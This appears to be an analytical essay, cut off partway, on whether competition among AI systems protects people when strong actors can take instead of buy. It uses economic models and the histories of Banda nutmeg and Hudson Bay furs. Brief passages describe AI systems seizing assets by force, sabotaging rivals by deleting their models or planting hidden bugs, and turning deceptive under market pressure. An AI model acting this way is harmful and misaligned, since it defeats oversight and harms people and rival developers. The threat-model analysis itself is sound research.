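# Do market analogies hold between rival AI systems that can take instead of buy?

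## Why buyers gain from rival sellers, and what enforcement adds

The market analogy is the argument that people caught between rival AI systems gain from the rivalry as customers gain from competing firms. It draws on industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies competition and monopoly, and mainly on the result that rival sellers bring prices down. Economists derived that result for firms that get what they want by buying and selling. A powerful AI system, or the company or state behind it, might also take things by force, threat or theft. How much of the analogy still holds in that case depends on enforcement, meaning whatever penalizes or hinders theft or breach of contract. Enforcement can come from a state, a rival, reputation or the victim's own resistance.

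### The argument as its users put it

The economist Robin Hanson makes the market analogy in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He thinks the most likely future is one where many organizations supply many AIs, and the best AI in each area has several similarly capable competitors. In that future, law and competition push suppliers toward systems that behave lawfully and give customers more of what they want. When a system misbehaves, its maker and its customers bear most of the consequences, so both have reason to test it. Brin (2026), a science fiction writer, makes a more political case that sufficiently diverse types of AI could check one another and prevent the creation of "monoliths".

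Hanson's account includes law alongside competition because he grants that a coalition of AIs could attempt a "grabby" revolution, seizing other people's assets, if it believed it had a temporary majority of force. Humans have done the same. He thinks the threat of legal punishment and social disapproval is the main thing stopping them today, helped by the fear that a first grab would make the next one easier, with the first grabbers as its targets.

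*Can't we limit damage from AI systems* objects that a customer cannot switch to a competing product after the first one has dismantled the military and the courts. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* accepts Hanson's picture of gradual, peaceful growth for the sake of argument, and asks how long property rights would keep AIs from taking resources by force. In a January 2026 blog post, Beren observes that much writing about the economy after human-level AI assumes many agents trading peacefully under human governments, law and property rights. Critics and defenders of the market analogy can therefore agree that there will be many AI systems and still disagree about whether people gain from it.

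### Undercutting, and how sabotage ends it

Suppose a seller can supply a good at a cost of 10, and a buyer would pay up to 30 for it. A lone seller can charge 30 and keep the whole gain of 20. If a second seller with the same cost arrives, it can win the customer by asking 29, the first can answer with 28, and so on. This process, which economists call undercutting, stops only near 10, where a further cut would mean selling at a loss. The buyer now keeps nearly all of the 20, even if neither seller cares about her welfare.

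Real markets fall short of this example because goods differ, sellers run out of stock, and buyers do not compare every price. Buyers still gain from rivalry between sellers, and the example shows how little they have to do to benefit.

If one seller then destroys the other's stock, at a cost of 5, it can charge 30 again and make a profit of 30 − 10 − 5 = 15, compared with roughly nothing under competition. The buyer's gain falls back to zero. Since both sellers have the same option, each also has a reason to strike first. For an AI developer, the stock could be a trained model. Beren lists several ways a leading system might hold back its competitors, including shutting down their computers, deleting every copy of their models, and planting small bugs that are hard to find.

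### A formal version for AI advice

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first posted in September 2025) states the market analogy mathematically. In it, a user consults several AI providers, none of which shares her goals. One example is a doctor who chooses treatments with the help of AI models built by drug companies. Each model favors good treatments, other things equal, but also favors its own maker's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel, so the average of the models' goals equals the doctor's.

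The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's:

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $u(a,y)$ is the user's payoff from taking action $a$ when the state of the world is $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ is provider $i$'s payoff from that action. The weights $w_i$ are zero or more and sum to one, $c$ is a constant, and the inequality has to hold for every action and state. No single provider's payoff needs to be close to the user's.

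In the version of the game closest to a market, each provider commits to a way of answering, and the user tries them all and signs up with the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium (where no provider could do better by changing its own behavior alone) she gets within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned provider would give her. The proof uses the same logic as undercutting in a market. If she got less than a perfectly aligned provider would give her, any provider could win her by switching to that provider's answers. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each one's payoff is at least as high under the present outcome as under the aligned one, and the same is true of any weighted average of their payoffs. One such average matches the user's own payoff to within $\varepsilon$ for each outcome, so she loses at most $2\varepsilon$.

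The paper also tests whether the condition is plausible. One test used 100 imperfect AI judges, made by rewording a single prompt. The best weighted combination of these judges had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single judge on ethical scenarios, and about 75 percent less on film ratings. This is an easy test, because companies with opposed interests may differ in ways that help the user less, but opinion polls and nine language models gave similar results. In simulated markets, adding a second provider gave the user a significant gain in most cases.

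The proof depends on the user's freedom to choose. In a follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that users "have a choice about which model to use". Even that freedom can be insufficient if each provider must offer one public model to everybody. A provider may then withhold information because of what some users would do with it, and in some equilibria nobody gets useful information from the models.

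In both papers, providers influence the world only by talking to users, and no provider can disable another. A courtroom example from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* helps show what disabling a rival would do. A judge gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor gains only from convictions, getting 2 if the defendant is guilty and 1 if innocent. The defense gains only from acquittals, getting 2 if the defendant is innocent and 1 if guilty. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so the condition holds, and when they compete she learns the truth and gets 2.

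A prosecutor who can silence the defense in this example has no reason to reveal anything, because a judge who knows only the odds will convict. The judge's expected payoff drops from 2 to 5/3, and the prosecutor's rises from 4/3 to 5/3. The prosecutor still benefits if silencing the defense uses up less than that gain of 1/3.

### What the law contributes

Three kinds of law keep the price low in the two-seller example. One is a ban on theft and destruction, which takes away the option of sabotage. Sabotage earned 15, so an expected penalty above 15 brings undercutting back; if the police catch one saboteur in two, the fine must exceed 30.

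Contract enforcement lets a buyer consider more sellers. Suppose a stranger offers the good for 12, payable in advance. The stranger earns 2 by delivering and 12 by keeping the money without delivering. A buyer who cannot sue will stay with the seller she knows, even at a much higher price, so the stranger's offer puts no pressure on other sellers' prices. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, calls this kind of cheating "peaceful theft" because it exploits the gap between payment and delivery. Violent theft exploits superior strength, and remedies for one kind of theft often fail against the other.

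Antitrust law deals with collusion, in which sellers agree not to compete. For example, two sellers could form a cartel, agreeing to hold the price at 30 and split the customers. Each would earn 20 per customer on half the customers, but a member that cut its price to 29 would earn 19 per customer on all of them. Cartels are therefore prone to cheating, though sellers who meet in the same market month after month can punish a cheat by returning to low prices. Contract enforcement alone would make collusion worse, because a court that upheld every agreement would also uphold the cartel's. Antitrust law makes such agreements an offense and lets authorities stop a seller from buying its rival. How strictly to enforce it is disputed. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, warns that action against AI companies' market power could raise prices and lower quality in the long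 run, because monopoly power can be essential for encouraging innovation.

Even with all three in place, lawful competition can harm a third party, meaning anyone who is not one of the rivals but is affected by their rivalry or their pact. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of pesticides. A firm that voluntarily chose a safer, more expensive product might just lose its business to one that did not, and AI could help firms find products whose harms are harder to trace. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimizing language models for market success made them misaligned, and points out that the public usually bears the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation.

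Competition is much older than antitrust law. Merchants had been undercutting one another for centuries before the United States passed its first federal antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, in 1890. So the claim that buyers gain from rivalry "only under a state" needs to be separated into a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that the gain disappears without a government to enforce property and contracts. The weak form is that the gain requires something to deter theft and breach of contract, and a government is one of several things that might do so. Adam Smith came close to the strong form in 1776 when he wrote, in a passage that Leeson quotes, that an owner of property can sleep securely for even a single night only under "the shelter of the civil magistrate".

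Leeson's own evidence counts against it. In the later nineteenth century, armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, traveled inland from the Angolan coast for ivory, beeswax and rubber. The villages that produced these goods had few guns and shared no government with the traders, who could often gain more by robbing them than by paying. The villagers responded by keeping little in store and trading on credit. A caravan handed over cloth, alcohol or tobacco, then came back for goods the villagers had harvested since the deal. A robber on the first visit would have found almost nothing. Because the caravan needed the villagers to repay it, it also had a reason to deter other caravans from attacking them.

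Interior producers' exports through Angola alone came to nearly $4 million a year by the end of the century. One traveler complained that villagers with plenty of cloth asked higher prices than his party could afford, which is roughly what rivalry among buyers should produce. The protection was incomplete, though, because villages could not hide livestock or slaves, and impatient caravans kept raiding for them. The record comes from about 20 European travelers, many of them traders.

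The weak form allows enforcement to protect some parties and not others. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that AIs could respect one another's property but ignore that of humans, who would lack the leverage to enforce it, much as people don't call a farmer a thief for taking his own hen's eggs. If two AIs could inspect each other's minds, neither would need a record of honesty toward humans to win the other's trust. The argument assumes AIs are so far ahead of humans that human resistance hardly matters. Where that holds, AI systems could compete briskly and have secure property among themselves without any benefit to people.

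### Buying or taking

The price examples leave out that a strong enough buyer can take a good instead of paying for it. In an invented example, a good is worth 100 to the buyer in each period, and its price is 60. The discount factor is 0.9, so a gain of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, and a gain of 1 two periods away is worth 0.81. A steady gain of 1 per period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

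Buying earns 40 a period, which is worth 400. Stealing once, at a cost of 20, brings in 80 and ends the trade, because the owner refuses to deal again. The remaining option is expropriation, which means taking the source of the good (land, a mine, a data center) and keeping it. If the source costs 200 to seize and 30 a period to run, expropriation yields 70 a period, which is worth 700, or 500 after subtracting the cost of seizure.

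| Choice | Price 60, discount factor 0.9 | Price 90, discount factor 0.9 | Price 60, discount factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy every period | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Steal once | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Seize the source | 500 | 500 | 150 |

Repeated dealing deters the theft, since the thief gives up 400 to get 80. It does not deter the seizure. An owner who has lost the mine has no future trade left to withhold. In general, seizure beats buying when

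$$K < \frac{p - r}{1 - \delta}$$

where $K$ is the one-off cost of seizing, $p$ the price, $r$ the running cost per period and $\delta$ the discount factor. In the example the right-hand side is 30/0.1 = 300, and the seizure costs only 200. How much the buyer values the good drops out altogether; what counts is the saving. The cost of seizure varies enormously from one good to another: the Dutch East India Company could conquer the few small Banda Islands where nutmeg grew, while the fur traders of Hudson Bay bought from hunters scattered across a vast hinterland.

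Economists usually expect patience to support cooperation, because a patient buyer has more to lose from a ruined relationship. That reasoning holds for theft, but a patient buyer also places more value on the future output of a stolen mine. In the table, the less patient buyer, with a discount factor of 0.8, prefers to keep paying.

Even deterring theft requires that the owner can end the trade. If the thief can return every period, pay 20 and take another 100, stealing is worth 800, more than any other option in the table, as long as the owner keeps producing. Leeson makes this point about boycotts, which work when the weaker side can move away. Villagers who stay put can refuse to trade with a caravan forever, but it can still rob them.

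Sellers usually want several customers competing for their goods, but when buyers can seize the goods instead, that competition puts the owner in more danger because it makes seizure more tempting. If buyers bid the price up to 90, continued buying is worth only 100, and seizure pays at any cost below 600, up from 300.

Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues (2011), in *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars*, find a related danger that comes from scarcity rather than rival bidders. In their model, one country sells an exhaustible resource to another, which can also arm and invade. When demand is inelastic, meaning that a 1 percent rise in price reduces the quantity bought by less than 1 percent, the remaining stock becomes more valuable as it shrinks, so the gain from invading grows. Competition among the selling country's firms makes this worse, because each firm is too small to move the price and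 ignores how its own sales bring war closer. Firms that expect a war also sell faster while they can, which brings it closer still.

A government that takes over pricing can slow sales and sometimes keep the peace. It can also cause a war that competing firms would have avoided, because the buyer must stay armed in every period to get good terms, and invading may be cheaper. The paper's historical example is the War of the Pacific (1879–1884), in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru for guano deposits after the deposits had risen in value. Chile's victory increased its treasury by 900 percent.

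In that model, only the buyer can arm and nobody comes to the seller's aid. Changing either assumption could change the outcome. So could doubt about whether the taker will keep what it took, which is Hanson's point about the first grabbers becoming the next targets. In the worked example, if the new owner has nothing to fall back on, a 2 percent chance in each period of losing the source for good is enough to make buying at 60 the better choice again. At a price of 90, the chance has to be about 15 percent for buying to be better.

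A rival can also defend the owner. At a price of 60, buying becomes the better choice again if the rival's help adds more than 100 to the cost of seizure; at 90, the help has to add more than 400. Beren expects AI systems of comparable power to form coalitions against any that grows too strong, although the evidence offered is mostly how people behave in multiplayer strategy games. Bidding up the price also weakens a rival's commercial reason to help. If the rival too values the good at 100 a period, it gains 400 in all from its own purchases at a price of 60, but only 100 at a price of 90. At the higher price, it would defend the owner mainly to keep an enemy from controlling the source.

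## The Banda Islands, where a buyer seized the source

The Banda Islands are a small group about 2,000 kilometers east of Java. When Dutch merchants first arrived in 1599, the islands supplied all the world's nutmeg and mace, two spices that come from the same fruit. Several groups of buyers competed for the harvest, and the islanders used that competition to get better terms. In 1621 one of the buyers, the Dutch East India Company, conquered the islands and turned them into plantations worked by slaves.

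### Several buyers for one harvest

The Bandanese had no king. Wealthy traders called orangkayas settled quarrels between villages and bargained with visiting merchants. Van Ittersum (2016), in *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands*, describes how the orangkayas played Javanese merchants off against each other, taking rice and Indian cloth in exchange for spices. The Portuguese, who came in the sixteenth century, traded on the same terms as the Javanese.

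The islanders were vulnerable because they had given most of their farmland to nutmeg trees and relied on other islands for rice and sago. The Angolan villagers in Leeson's account protected themselves by keeping little that a robber could carry off. But nutmeg trees cannot be hidden or moved, and a navy that controls the sea around a small island can starve the growers.

*Armed Incidents and Unpaid Bills* (Loth, 1995) reports that the Dutch paid 6 reals (Spanish silver coins) per bahar (roughly 275 kilograms) in 1599. That was probably the price of nutmeg, because mace cost ten times as much as nutmeg in a later treaty. Mace occasionally sold in Amsterdam for two or three hundred times its purchase price, but ordinary margins were smaller. *Slavery and the perkeniersstelsel on the Banda Islands in the 1690's* (Berends, 2020) gives sale prices for 1641 of about 53 times the purchase price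 for nutmeg, 11 times for mace and 2.7 times for pepper. These figures don't subtract what the company spent on ships, forts and soldiers.

Rivalry between the Dutch and English companies helped the Bandanese at first. In 1615 two English merchants slipped past the Dutch to the island of Pulo Ai and asked to set up a permanent trading post. They hoped to avoid loading a ship at high prices, and argued that mace was as cheap in England as in Asia. The islanders insisted on a price that gave them a profit, and told the English to load and leave as the Javanese did. An English ship sailed that September full of nutmeg and mace. A Dutch official, Cornelis Dedel, later complained that the Bandanese had always preferred to "trade with two nations rather than one".

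### How the company compared the costs

The Dutch directors wanted to be the only buyer. In April 1608 they told Pieter Verhoef, whose fleet was already on its way to Asia, to build forts with the inhabitants' consent, "keeping their trade for ourselves alone". Verhoef landed on the island of Neira a year later, drove off its people and began a fort. In May 1609 the Bandanese invited him to negotiate, then ambushed and killed him. His successor went to war and in August obtained a treaty that reserved the whole harvest for the company. Loth reports that the directors first put their monopoly policy into official instructions that November.

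Enforcing the monopoly was harder. A punitive expedition failed in 1610, and the company's planners looked for cheaper methods. In secret instructions of May 1612, Hendrik Brouwer advised the governor-general to cut the islands' trade with Java, build another fort and kill anyone who resisted. He also proposed destroying some of the nutmeg trees, the islanders' only source of income, to pressure them at much less cost than storming their strongholds. The proposal makes sense only if the company cared more about controlling the harvest than about its size.

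By 1614 the directors were considering conquest. They wrote that their forces elsewhere in the region were now more secure, so it was time to think about overrunning the Bandanese, killing their leaders, driving out the rest and bringing in other people. The company now had soldiers to spare, although the islands were no weaker than before.

Conquest remained difficult even then. Defenders drove a Dutch landing force off Pulo Ai in May 1615. The company took the island in the spring of 1616, and at least 400 people tried to escape by boat, many of whom drowned. A Dutch officer said that another reason for the attack was that the English had their eye on the island. As a second buyer, the English had given the islanders a better price, but their interest also gave the Dutch a reason to hurry.

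After the conquest of Pulo Ai, the company found that it needed the people it had driven away. The few skilled workers left could harvest only a quarter of the trees. On Neira, the company had tried to replace the missing workers with people it had kidnapped from Siau, an island to the north. In June 1616, men from the neighboring island of Pulo Run carried off 84 of them. Laurens Reael, who became governor-general that month, thought the Bandanese did this because they knew how badly off they would be if the company could harvest spices without them. He told the directors in 1617 that it would "be rather unproductive to possess a land without people".

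The islanders' skill therefore gave them some protection, but only while the company had no other source of labor. The directors had been considering replacing them since at least 1614.

### A contract with one enforcer

The company's treaty of May 3, 1616, with orangkayas from several islands set prices of 10 reals per bahar for nutmeg and 100 for mace. The Bandanese could sell to nobody else, and the translated extract in *1616 Treaty between the Company and the Bandanese* names the English, French, Javanese and Malays among the forbidden buyers. If anyone else obtained spices, the Bandanese had to help recover them, by violence if necessary. They also could not go to sea without the Dutch governor's knowledge and a passport, and the company could search their boats and confiscate any without a passport.

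In return, the company offered protection against Spain and Portugal. *Treaties, Trade and Violence* describes this exchange as the company's standard arrangement in the region, in which a local ruler promised to sell the harvest at a fixed price and the company answered any breach with force. No court had authority over the two sides, so the company itself decided when a ruler had broken the contract and carried out the punishment.

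The Bandanese had no equivalent remedy. Before 1609, if the Dutch failed to bring enough rice or cloth, the islanders sold their spices to someone who did, but the treaties made this a breach. Dedel admitted in May 1617 that the company might not be able to meet its obligations that year, because a ship carrying textiles had sunk and few rice ships had arrived. He added that Asian merchants offered more goods at lower prices. If a hungry village traded with a passing ship rather than go without food, it gave the Dutch grounds for war.

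Breaches were also likely because the signatories could not speak for everyone. By its terms, the treaty of August 1609 bound all the islands, but nobody from Pulo Ai or Pulo Run was a party to it. Reael observed that orangkayas reached agreement only with great difficulty and that younger men often broke promises their elders had made. The company kept signing treaties with anyone willing. In early 1618 another peace collapsed after the Dutch captured three local vessels that had no passports.

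Van Ittersum shows that company officials took these documents seriously. They copied and notarized them and sent them to Europe, where the company used them to argue that it was defending its contracts and fighting a just war. The English did the same with their own treaties. Contract enforcement in Banda eliminated the sellers' choice of buyers because the strongest buyer did the enforcing, whereas in the two-seller example it gave a buyer more sellers to choose from.

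### What English rivalry gave the islanders

English traders gave the Bandanese another buyer and some means of resistance. The Dutch accused William Keeling, who traded there in 1609, of selling guns and ammunition to the islanders. In December 1616 Nathaniel Courthope landed on Pulo Run with two ships, rice and cannon, and built batteries there and on a nearby islet. Four months later Reael decided against an assault. He had at most 350 soldiers, and his ships would have had to anchor within range of the English guns. On at least this one small island, a rival buyer's help had made seizure difficult enough to deter an assault.

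In return for English protection from the Dutch, the people of Pulo Run signed a treaty giving King James I sovereignty over their island and promising to sell their nutmeg and mace only to the English. The terms were friendlier than the Dutch ones, with guarantees for religion, property and women, but the English also wanted a monopoly.

English help was also unreliable. In March 1616 Samuel Castleton reached Pulo Ai with an English squadron and prepared to fight a Dutch fleet. He then discovered that its commander, Jan Dirkszoon Lam, was an old friend who had rescued him from a Portuguese ship four years earlier. They agreed that the English merchants on the island would stay neutral. Castleton sailed away the same day, and Lam attacked eleven days later.

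On Pulo Run, Courthope lost both his ships within months. The head of the English trading post in Java refused to send a relief force in 1617, and in April 1618 the Dutch captured two more English ships bringing rice. The Dutch blockade also starved the other islands. Dedel wrote of Bandanese who looked like skeletons, and in April 1617 the people of Great Banda, the largest island, made peace on worse terms than before. Courthope held out until October 1620, when the Dutch intercepted his boat and shot him. Pulo Run produced few spices, so it was valuable to the English mainly as a way into the other islands, but their company never committed enough ships to keep that way open.

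### The treaty of 1619 and the conquest of 1621

The Dutch Republic and England were allies in Europe, and their governments wanted the fighting in Asia to stop. In 1619 the two companies concluded a Treaty of Defence in London that made the rivals partners in a cartel. The English would get one third of the region's spices in return for paying one third of the cost of the Dutch garrisons. The Bandanese, whose harvest the companies were dividing, had no part in the negotiations.

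Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the new Dutch governor-general, was furious and wrote that the English had no claim to "a single grain of sand" on the beaches of the Spice Islands. But the treaty helped him when he invaded Great Banda, because the English merchants in Java and the few Englishmen on Pulo Run did not dare to support the islanders against an official ally. Loth notes that guns the English had brought in earlier still caused Dutch casualties, and that the Dutch found three English advisers on the island. The English company gained little from the treaty because it could not pay its share of the costs, and its president in Asia ordered his merchants out of the Spice Islands in January 1623.

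Coen arrived in February 1621 with 16 warships and nearly 1,000 soldiers. His men conquered Great Banda, and he had 48 orangkayas tried and executed, according to van Ittersum. Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor* gives the number as 44. The company shipped nearly 800 islanders to Batavia (now Jakarta) as captives. Only about 1,000 of the estimated 15,000 original inhabitants remained on the islands.

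The difference of 14,000 includes captives and refugees, though it is often read as a death toll. According to the Atlas, most of the dead had fled into the mountains and died there of hunger and hardship, while an unknown number of people escaped by boat. The descendants of those who escaped kept their culture alive elsewhere, as Janti (2024) reports in *New book offers new perspective on Banda massacre*. Twelve years of war and blockade had also killed or driven away many people before Coen arrived. No exact count of the deaths is possible. Some scholars call the campaign a genocide, and Dutch contemporaries also condemned Coen's cruelty.

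The company divided the nutmeg land into plots and assigned them to tenants, many of them its former soldiers. It initially supplied each plot with 20 to 30 slaves, and bought the whole crop at a fixed price. By 1638 slaves made up about two thirds of the population, and some of them were Bandanese. Hsu (2021), in *The Perkeniersstelsel*, finds that the Bandanese slaves' skill in growing nutmeg gave them closer ties to their holders than slaves had elsewhere, and that company records describe some refugees as returning to slavery voluntarily. These refugees may have had little choice, because their society had been destroyed.

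The new system took years to work well, and a local governor reported only in 1639 that supply had become stable. It also produced less nutmeg, or at least shipped less. Portuguese and Spanish estimates from the sixteenth century put annual exports at 6,000 to 7,000 bahar, whereas the company shipped about 700 to the Netherlands in 1641. The 1641 figure excludes anything sold in Asia, so the true fall was probably smaller. Some of the fall was deliberate, since the Dutch restricted cultivation to three islands and stripped bark from trees to stop them flowering. The monopoly lasted until the nineteenth century.

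### Why nutmeg and not pepper

The same two companies also competed for pepper, which they continued to buy. *Mercantilism as Strategic Trade Policy* (Irwin, 1991) analyzes this trade as a duopoly, a market with two main sellers, in which each company chose how much pepper to ship to Europe. In 1622 the English shipped about 1.6 million pounds and the Dutch about 2.3 million. Both paid roughly £19 per thousand pounds of pepper in Asia, spent about £15 more on shipping, and sold it for about £83 in Europe.

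Pepper came from many places, so neither company could dictate terms to its suppliers. The purchase price stayed roughly constant in the early 1620s even when the quantity the English bought changed. In Europe, pepper prices fell by about a quarter between 1609 and 1626 as the trade grew. Customers there gained from rivalry much as the market analogy predicts. The 1619 agreement divided the pepper trade equally between the companies, but Irwin writes that their own conduct soon made the agreement moot.

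The Dutch used force in the pepper trade, destroying the town of Jakarta in 1619 and blockading Bantam, a pepper port whose ruler had suspended trade when he saw fit. But they did not take over pepper growing as they did nutmeg growing.

The difficulty of conquest explains part of this difference. The nutmeg plantations covered three islands totaling 46 square kilometers, and their people depended on imported food and had no state to organize a common defense. The company was strong at sea and weak on land, as Hsu emphasizes, so it could handle a small archipelago much more easily than the hinterlands of many pepper ports. Banda was still hard to conquer. Besides the failures of 1610 and 1615, an attack on Great Banda by 580 soldiers failed in 1618. The difficulty depended on how many ships and men the company could concentrate there, and on whether the English would interfere.

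By conquering Banda, the company shut out every other buyer. It saved almost nothing on the purchase price, the only gain that the buy-or-take calculation counted. By the 1641 figures, it paid growers less than 2 percent of nutmeg's sale price, and after the conquest it still had to pay its own tenants and maintain garrisons. But if a rival's sales had lowered the European price of nutmeg by a tenth, the company would have lost five times as much as it spent on buying the nutmeg.

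Pepper offered a similar prize in principle. On Irwin's figures, the Dutch company spent about £43,000 on pepper in 1622. His model puts the two companies' maximum joint profit at £188,000, against a Dutch profit of about £110,000, so a monopoly would have been worth up to £78,000 more a year to the Dutch company. The model relies on an assumption about how strongly demand responded to price, for which no data exist. Conquering a few islands was enough to exclude every other buyer from Banda, but a company that seized one pepper port would have captured very little of that gain, because its rival could have bought pepper elsewhere.

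Nutmeg differed from pepper in two ways. Its source was easier to seize, and seizing it brought a monopoly. Both differences arose because the world's nutmeg supply was concentrated in one small place, and comparing these two cases cannot show which difference mattered more. Furs resembled pepper in both respects.

State strategy is a rival explanation. In 1602 the Dutch government merged competing merchant groups into one company and empowered it to make treaties, acquire land and build forts, powers the English company lacked. The government also shielded the managers from shareholders and paid them 1 percent of the proceeds from each returning voyage, so they had reason to prefer growth to dividends. The Dutch were at war with Spain and Portugal for much of this period and wanted strongholds in Asia. These facts help explain why the Dutch rather than the English conquered Banda, but not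 why the same company, under the same charter, bought pepper rather than seizing its source.

The islands' political organization may also have mattered. Hsu reports a common scholarly view that the company imposed a plantation system because Bandanese society had so little hierarchy. In the clove islands to the north, the company could make agreements with the Sultan of Ternate, who had subjects to command and revenues to protect, but nobody on Banda could reliably deliver the harvest.

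Judging by the record, Coen had less influence on the decision to conquer the islands than on how the conquest was carried out, though many accounts blame the conquest on him personally. The directors were considering a plan to kill or expel the Bandanese three years before they chose him as governor-general. Reael, whom historians often portray as the gentler man, seized English ships, enforced the blockade and ordered the failed assault of 1618. But he also warned that the islands were of little use without their people, and objected to shutting out Asian merchants. Under a governor-general with his views, the company might well have still conquered Great Banda but kept far more of the Bandanese there to work the trees.

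## The Hudson Bay fur trade, where rivals kept buying

The Hudson's Bay Company had a charter, forts and a European rival, like the Dutch company that conquered the nutmeg islands, but it bought furs for two centuries without seizing the people or the land that supplied them. For most of that time, no government enforced property or contracts between the company and Native hunters. The hunters still got better prices where traders competed for their furs, which is strong evidence against the claim that competition helps only under a state. However, the higher prices also led hunters to kill too many beaver. The rivalry later turned violent, and a merger ended it in 1821.

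### Trade without a court

The English Crown chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670 to trade in the lands around the bay. European hatters wanted beaver because its short underfur makes a strong, waterproof felt. The economists Carlos and Lewis, who have studied the company's unusually complete accounts, describe how it built posts on the bay and waited for Native traders to bring furs down the rivers. The French instead went inland to meet the hunters.

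The charter let the company make and enforce laws. In 1815, the company said it had rarely done so except to regulate its own employees (Bradford and Connors 2020, *The Making of a Company Colony*). If a manager and a hunter disagreed, neither could take the other to court.

They traded in "made beaver", a unit equal to the value of one prime beaver skin. At York Factory, the company's largest post, the official price of a blanket was 7 made beaver and that of a gallon of brandy was 4. Managers usually charged more than the official prices, but they also gave presents before trading began. Carlos and Lewis (2001), in *Agents of their Own Desires*, take both into account to measure what Native traders received. In 1730 those traders brought York Factory furs with an official value of 47,656 made beaver, and left with goods worth 31,834 and presents worth 1,900. The price index for that year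 is therefore

$$100 \times \frac{31{,}834 + 1{,}900}{47{,}656} \approx 70.8$$

An index of 100 would mean trade at the official prices. A lower figure does not show that the company cheated anyone, because the company had to cover wages and shipping out of the difference. The index is useful for comparing years.

Some historians doubt that prices explain much about this trade. *The Indian and the Fur Trade*, a survey of the literature, describes a view that gift-giving made the trade formal and social as well as economic. Presents made up less than 6 percent of what Native traders received at York Factory in 1730, but they may have mattered more than their cost suggests. Farther south, traders gave Ojibwe hunters goods on credit in the fall and collected furs in the spring. Custom helped enforce these contracts, as courts do elsewhere. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Gift Giving* explains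 that the Ojibwe took such obligations seriously and liked to show that they could be trusted.

### Why the furs were hard to seize

A manager could have robbed a party of hunters when it reached the fort, but the company would have gained one season's furs and lost many later ones. Families and communities decided for themselves whether to make the journey, which could be several hundred miles long. They would have heard about a robbery, because Native traders carried news between the posts and sometimes even carried the managers' letters.

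Expropriation would have been harder still. York Factory drew its furs from nearly a million square kilometers, where about 8,600 Cree, Assiniboine and Ojibwe lived, or one person for every 116 square kilometers. Only Native people hunted and trapped there, and the company had no other workers with their skills. They were also armed. Guns, powder and shot made up roughly a third of what they bought at York Factory in 1740. The company's posts also relied on them for some food.

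The company also disliked war among its suppliers, because fighting interrupted the fur supply. It tried to use its influence to promote peace, and it set up a separate post at Churchill for Athabascan-speaking groups who were old enemies of the Cree. Carlos and Lewis conclude that neither the company nor the hunters could coerce the other.

Europeans who wanted land had different incentives from those who wanted furs. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* describes settlers who arrived with royal charters to land that tribes already claimed, so each side had to either press its claim or give it up. A farmer could use land without the people who lived on it, but a fur company needed local people to get furs.

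The European rivals did take things from each other. In 1686 the French captured two of the company's posts, Fort Albany and Rupert's House, and kept them until 1693. The threat of conquest ended only in 1713, when Britain and France agreed in the Treaty of Utrecht that the land draining into Hudson Bay was British. Hunters did not need a state to protect their sales, but governments helped keep the competition going, because the treaty made it harder for one buyer to remove the other by force.

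### French competition and European prices

The price index at Fort Albany stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. It jumped to 81 in 1732, when a French trader named la Vérendrye entered the area. At York Factory, where the index had been about 70 since 1724, it jumped in 1738, the year la Vérendrye opened a post in York Factory's hinterland. By the early 1750s York Factory's index had reached 115, so the same furs bought about 64 percent more goods than before.

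Beaver was also becoming more valuable in Europe. The average London price of a pelt was usually between 5 and 5.5 shillings from 1713 to 1722, between 7 and 9 for most of the next two decades, and around 12 after that. This could have raised prices at the posts even without the French, but the timing suggests that competition mattered more, at least at first. In 1729 a pelt sold in London for 9.56 shillings, while Fort Albany's index was still near 70. In 1732, when the index jumped, the London price was only 7.12. York Factory's jump in 1738 did not follow a rise in London prices either, since London pelts sold for about the same as in 1736.

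Churchill provides a better test, because the French did not compete there. Carlos and Lewis (1999), in *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade*, find that when European prices rose, the company paid hunters more at Fort Albany and York Factory, but its prices at Churchill changed little. Churchill also differed from the other posts in ways such as its location and the people it served. Still, Churchill's record and the timing of the jumps suggest that hunters shared in the higher European prices mainly where they had another buyer.

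The two causes were connected. French traders could afford to move farther inland only because European prices had risen, so higher prices helped hunters partly by attracting a competitor. Hunters still gained only part of the increase. London prices more than doubled between the 1710s and the 1750s, while York Factory's index rose by less than two thirds.

The index leaves out the quality of the goods. Before the French arrived, the company's directors in London spent decades trying to satisfy Native customers, who rejected hatchets that broke in the cold and guns that burst. In 1739 the manager at York Factory sent them a list of nineteen kinds of faulty goods, including rings too wide for most women's fingers. As competition raised the cost of furs, the directors became less patient with complaints. In 1762 they recommended getting rid of unpopular beads by "mixing a very few at a time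 among the others". Worse goods may therefore have offset some of the gain in price, although hunters who disliked them could trade with the French.

Carlos and Lewis find that Native hunters worked harder when fur prices rose, and spent more of their income on cloth, tobacco, alcohol and other luxuries. Many historians used to believe that hunters wanted a fixed amount of European goods and would bring in fewer furs if prices rose. Binnema (2012), reviewing Carlos and Lewis's 2010 book *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, calls their evidence on this point compelling. He is less sure what to make of their comparison of living standards, in which they judge that Native people had real incomes similar to those of poor English families.

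### How higher prices depleted the beaver

No one counted beaver in the eighteenth century. Carlos and Lewis estimate their numbers from the company's fur records and a standard model of how animal populations grow:

$$F(X) = aX\left(1-\frac{X}{M}\right)$$

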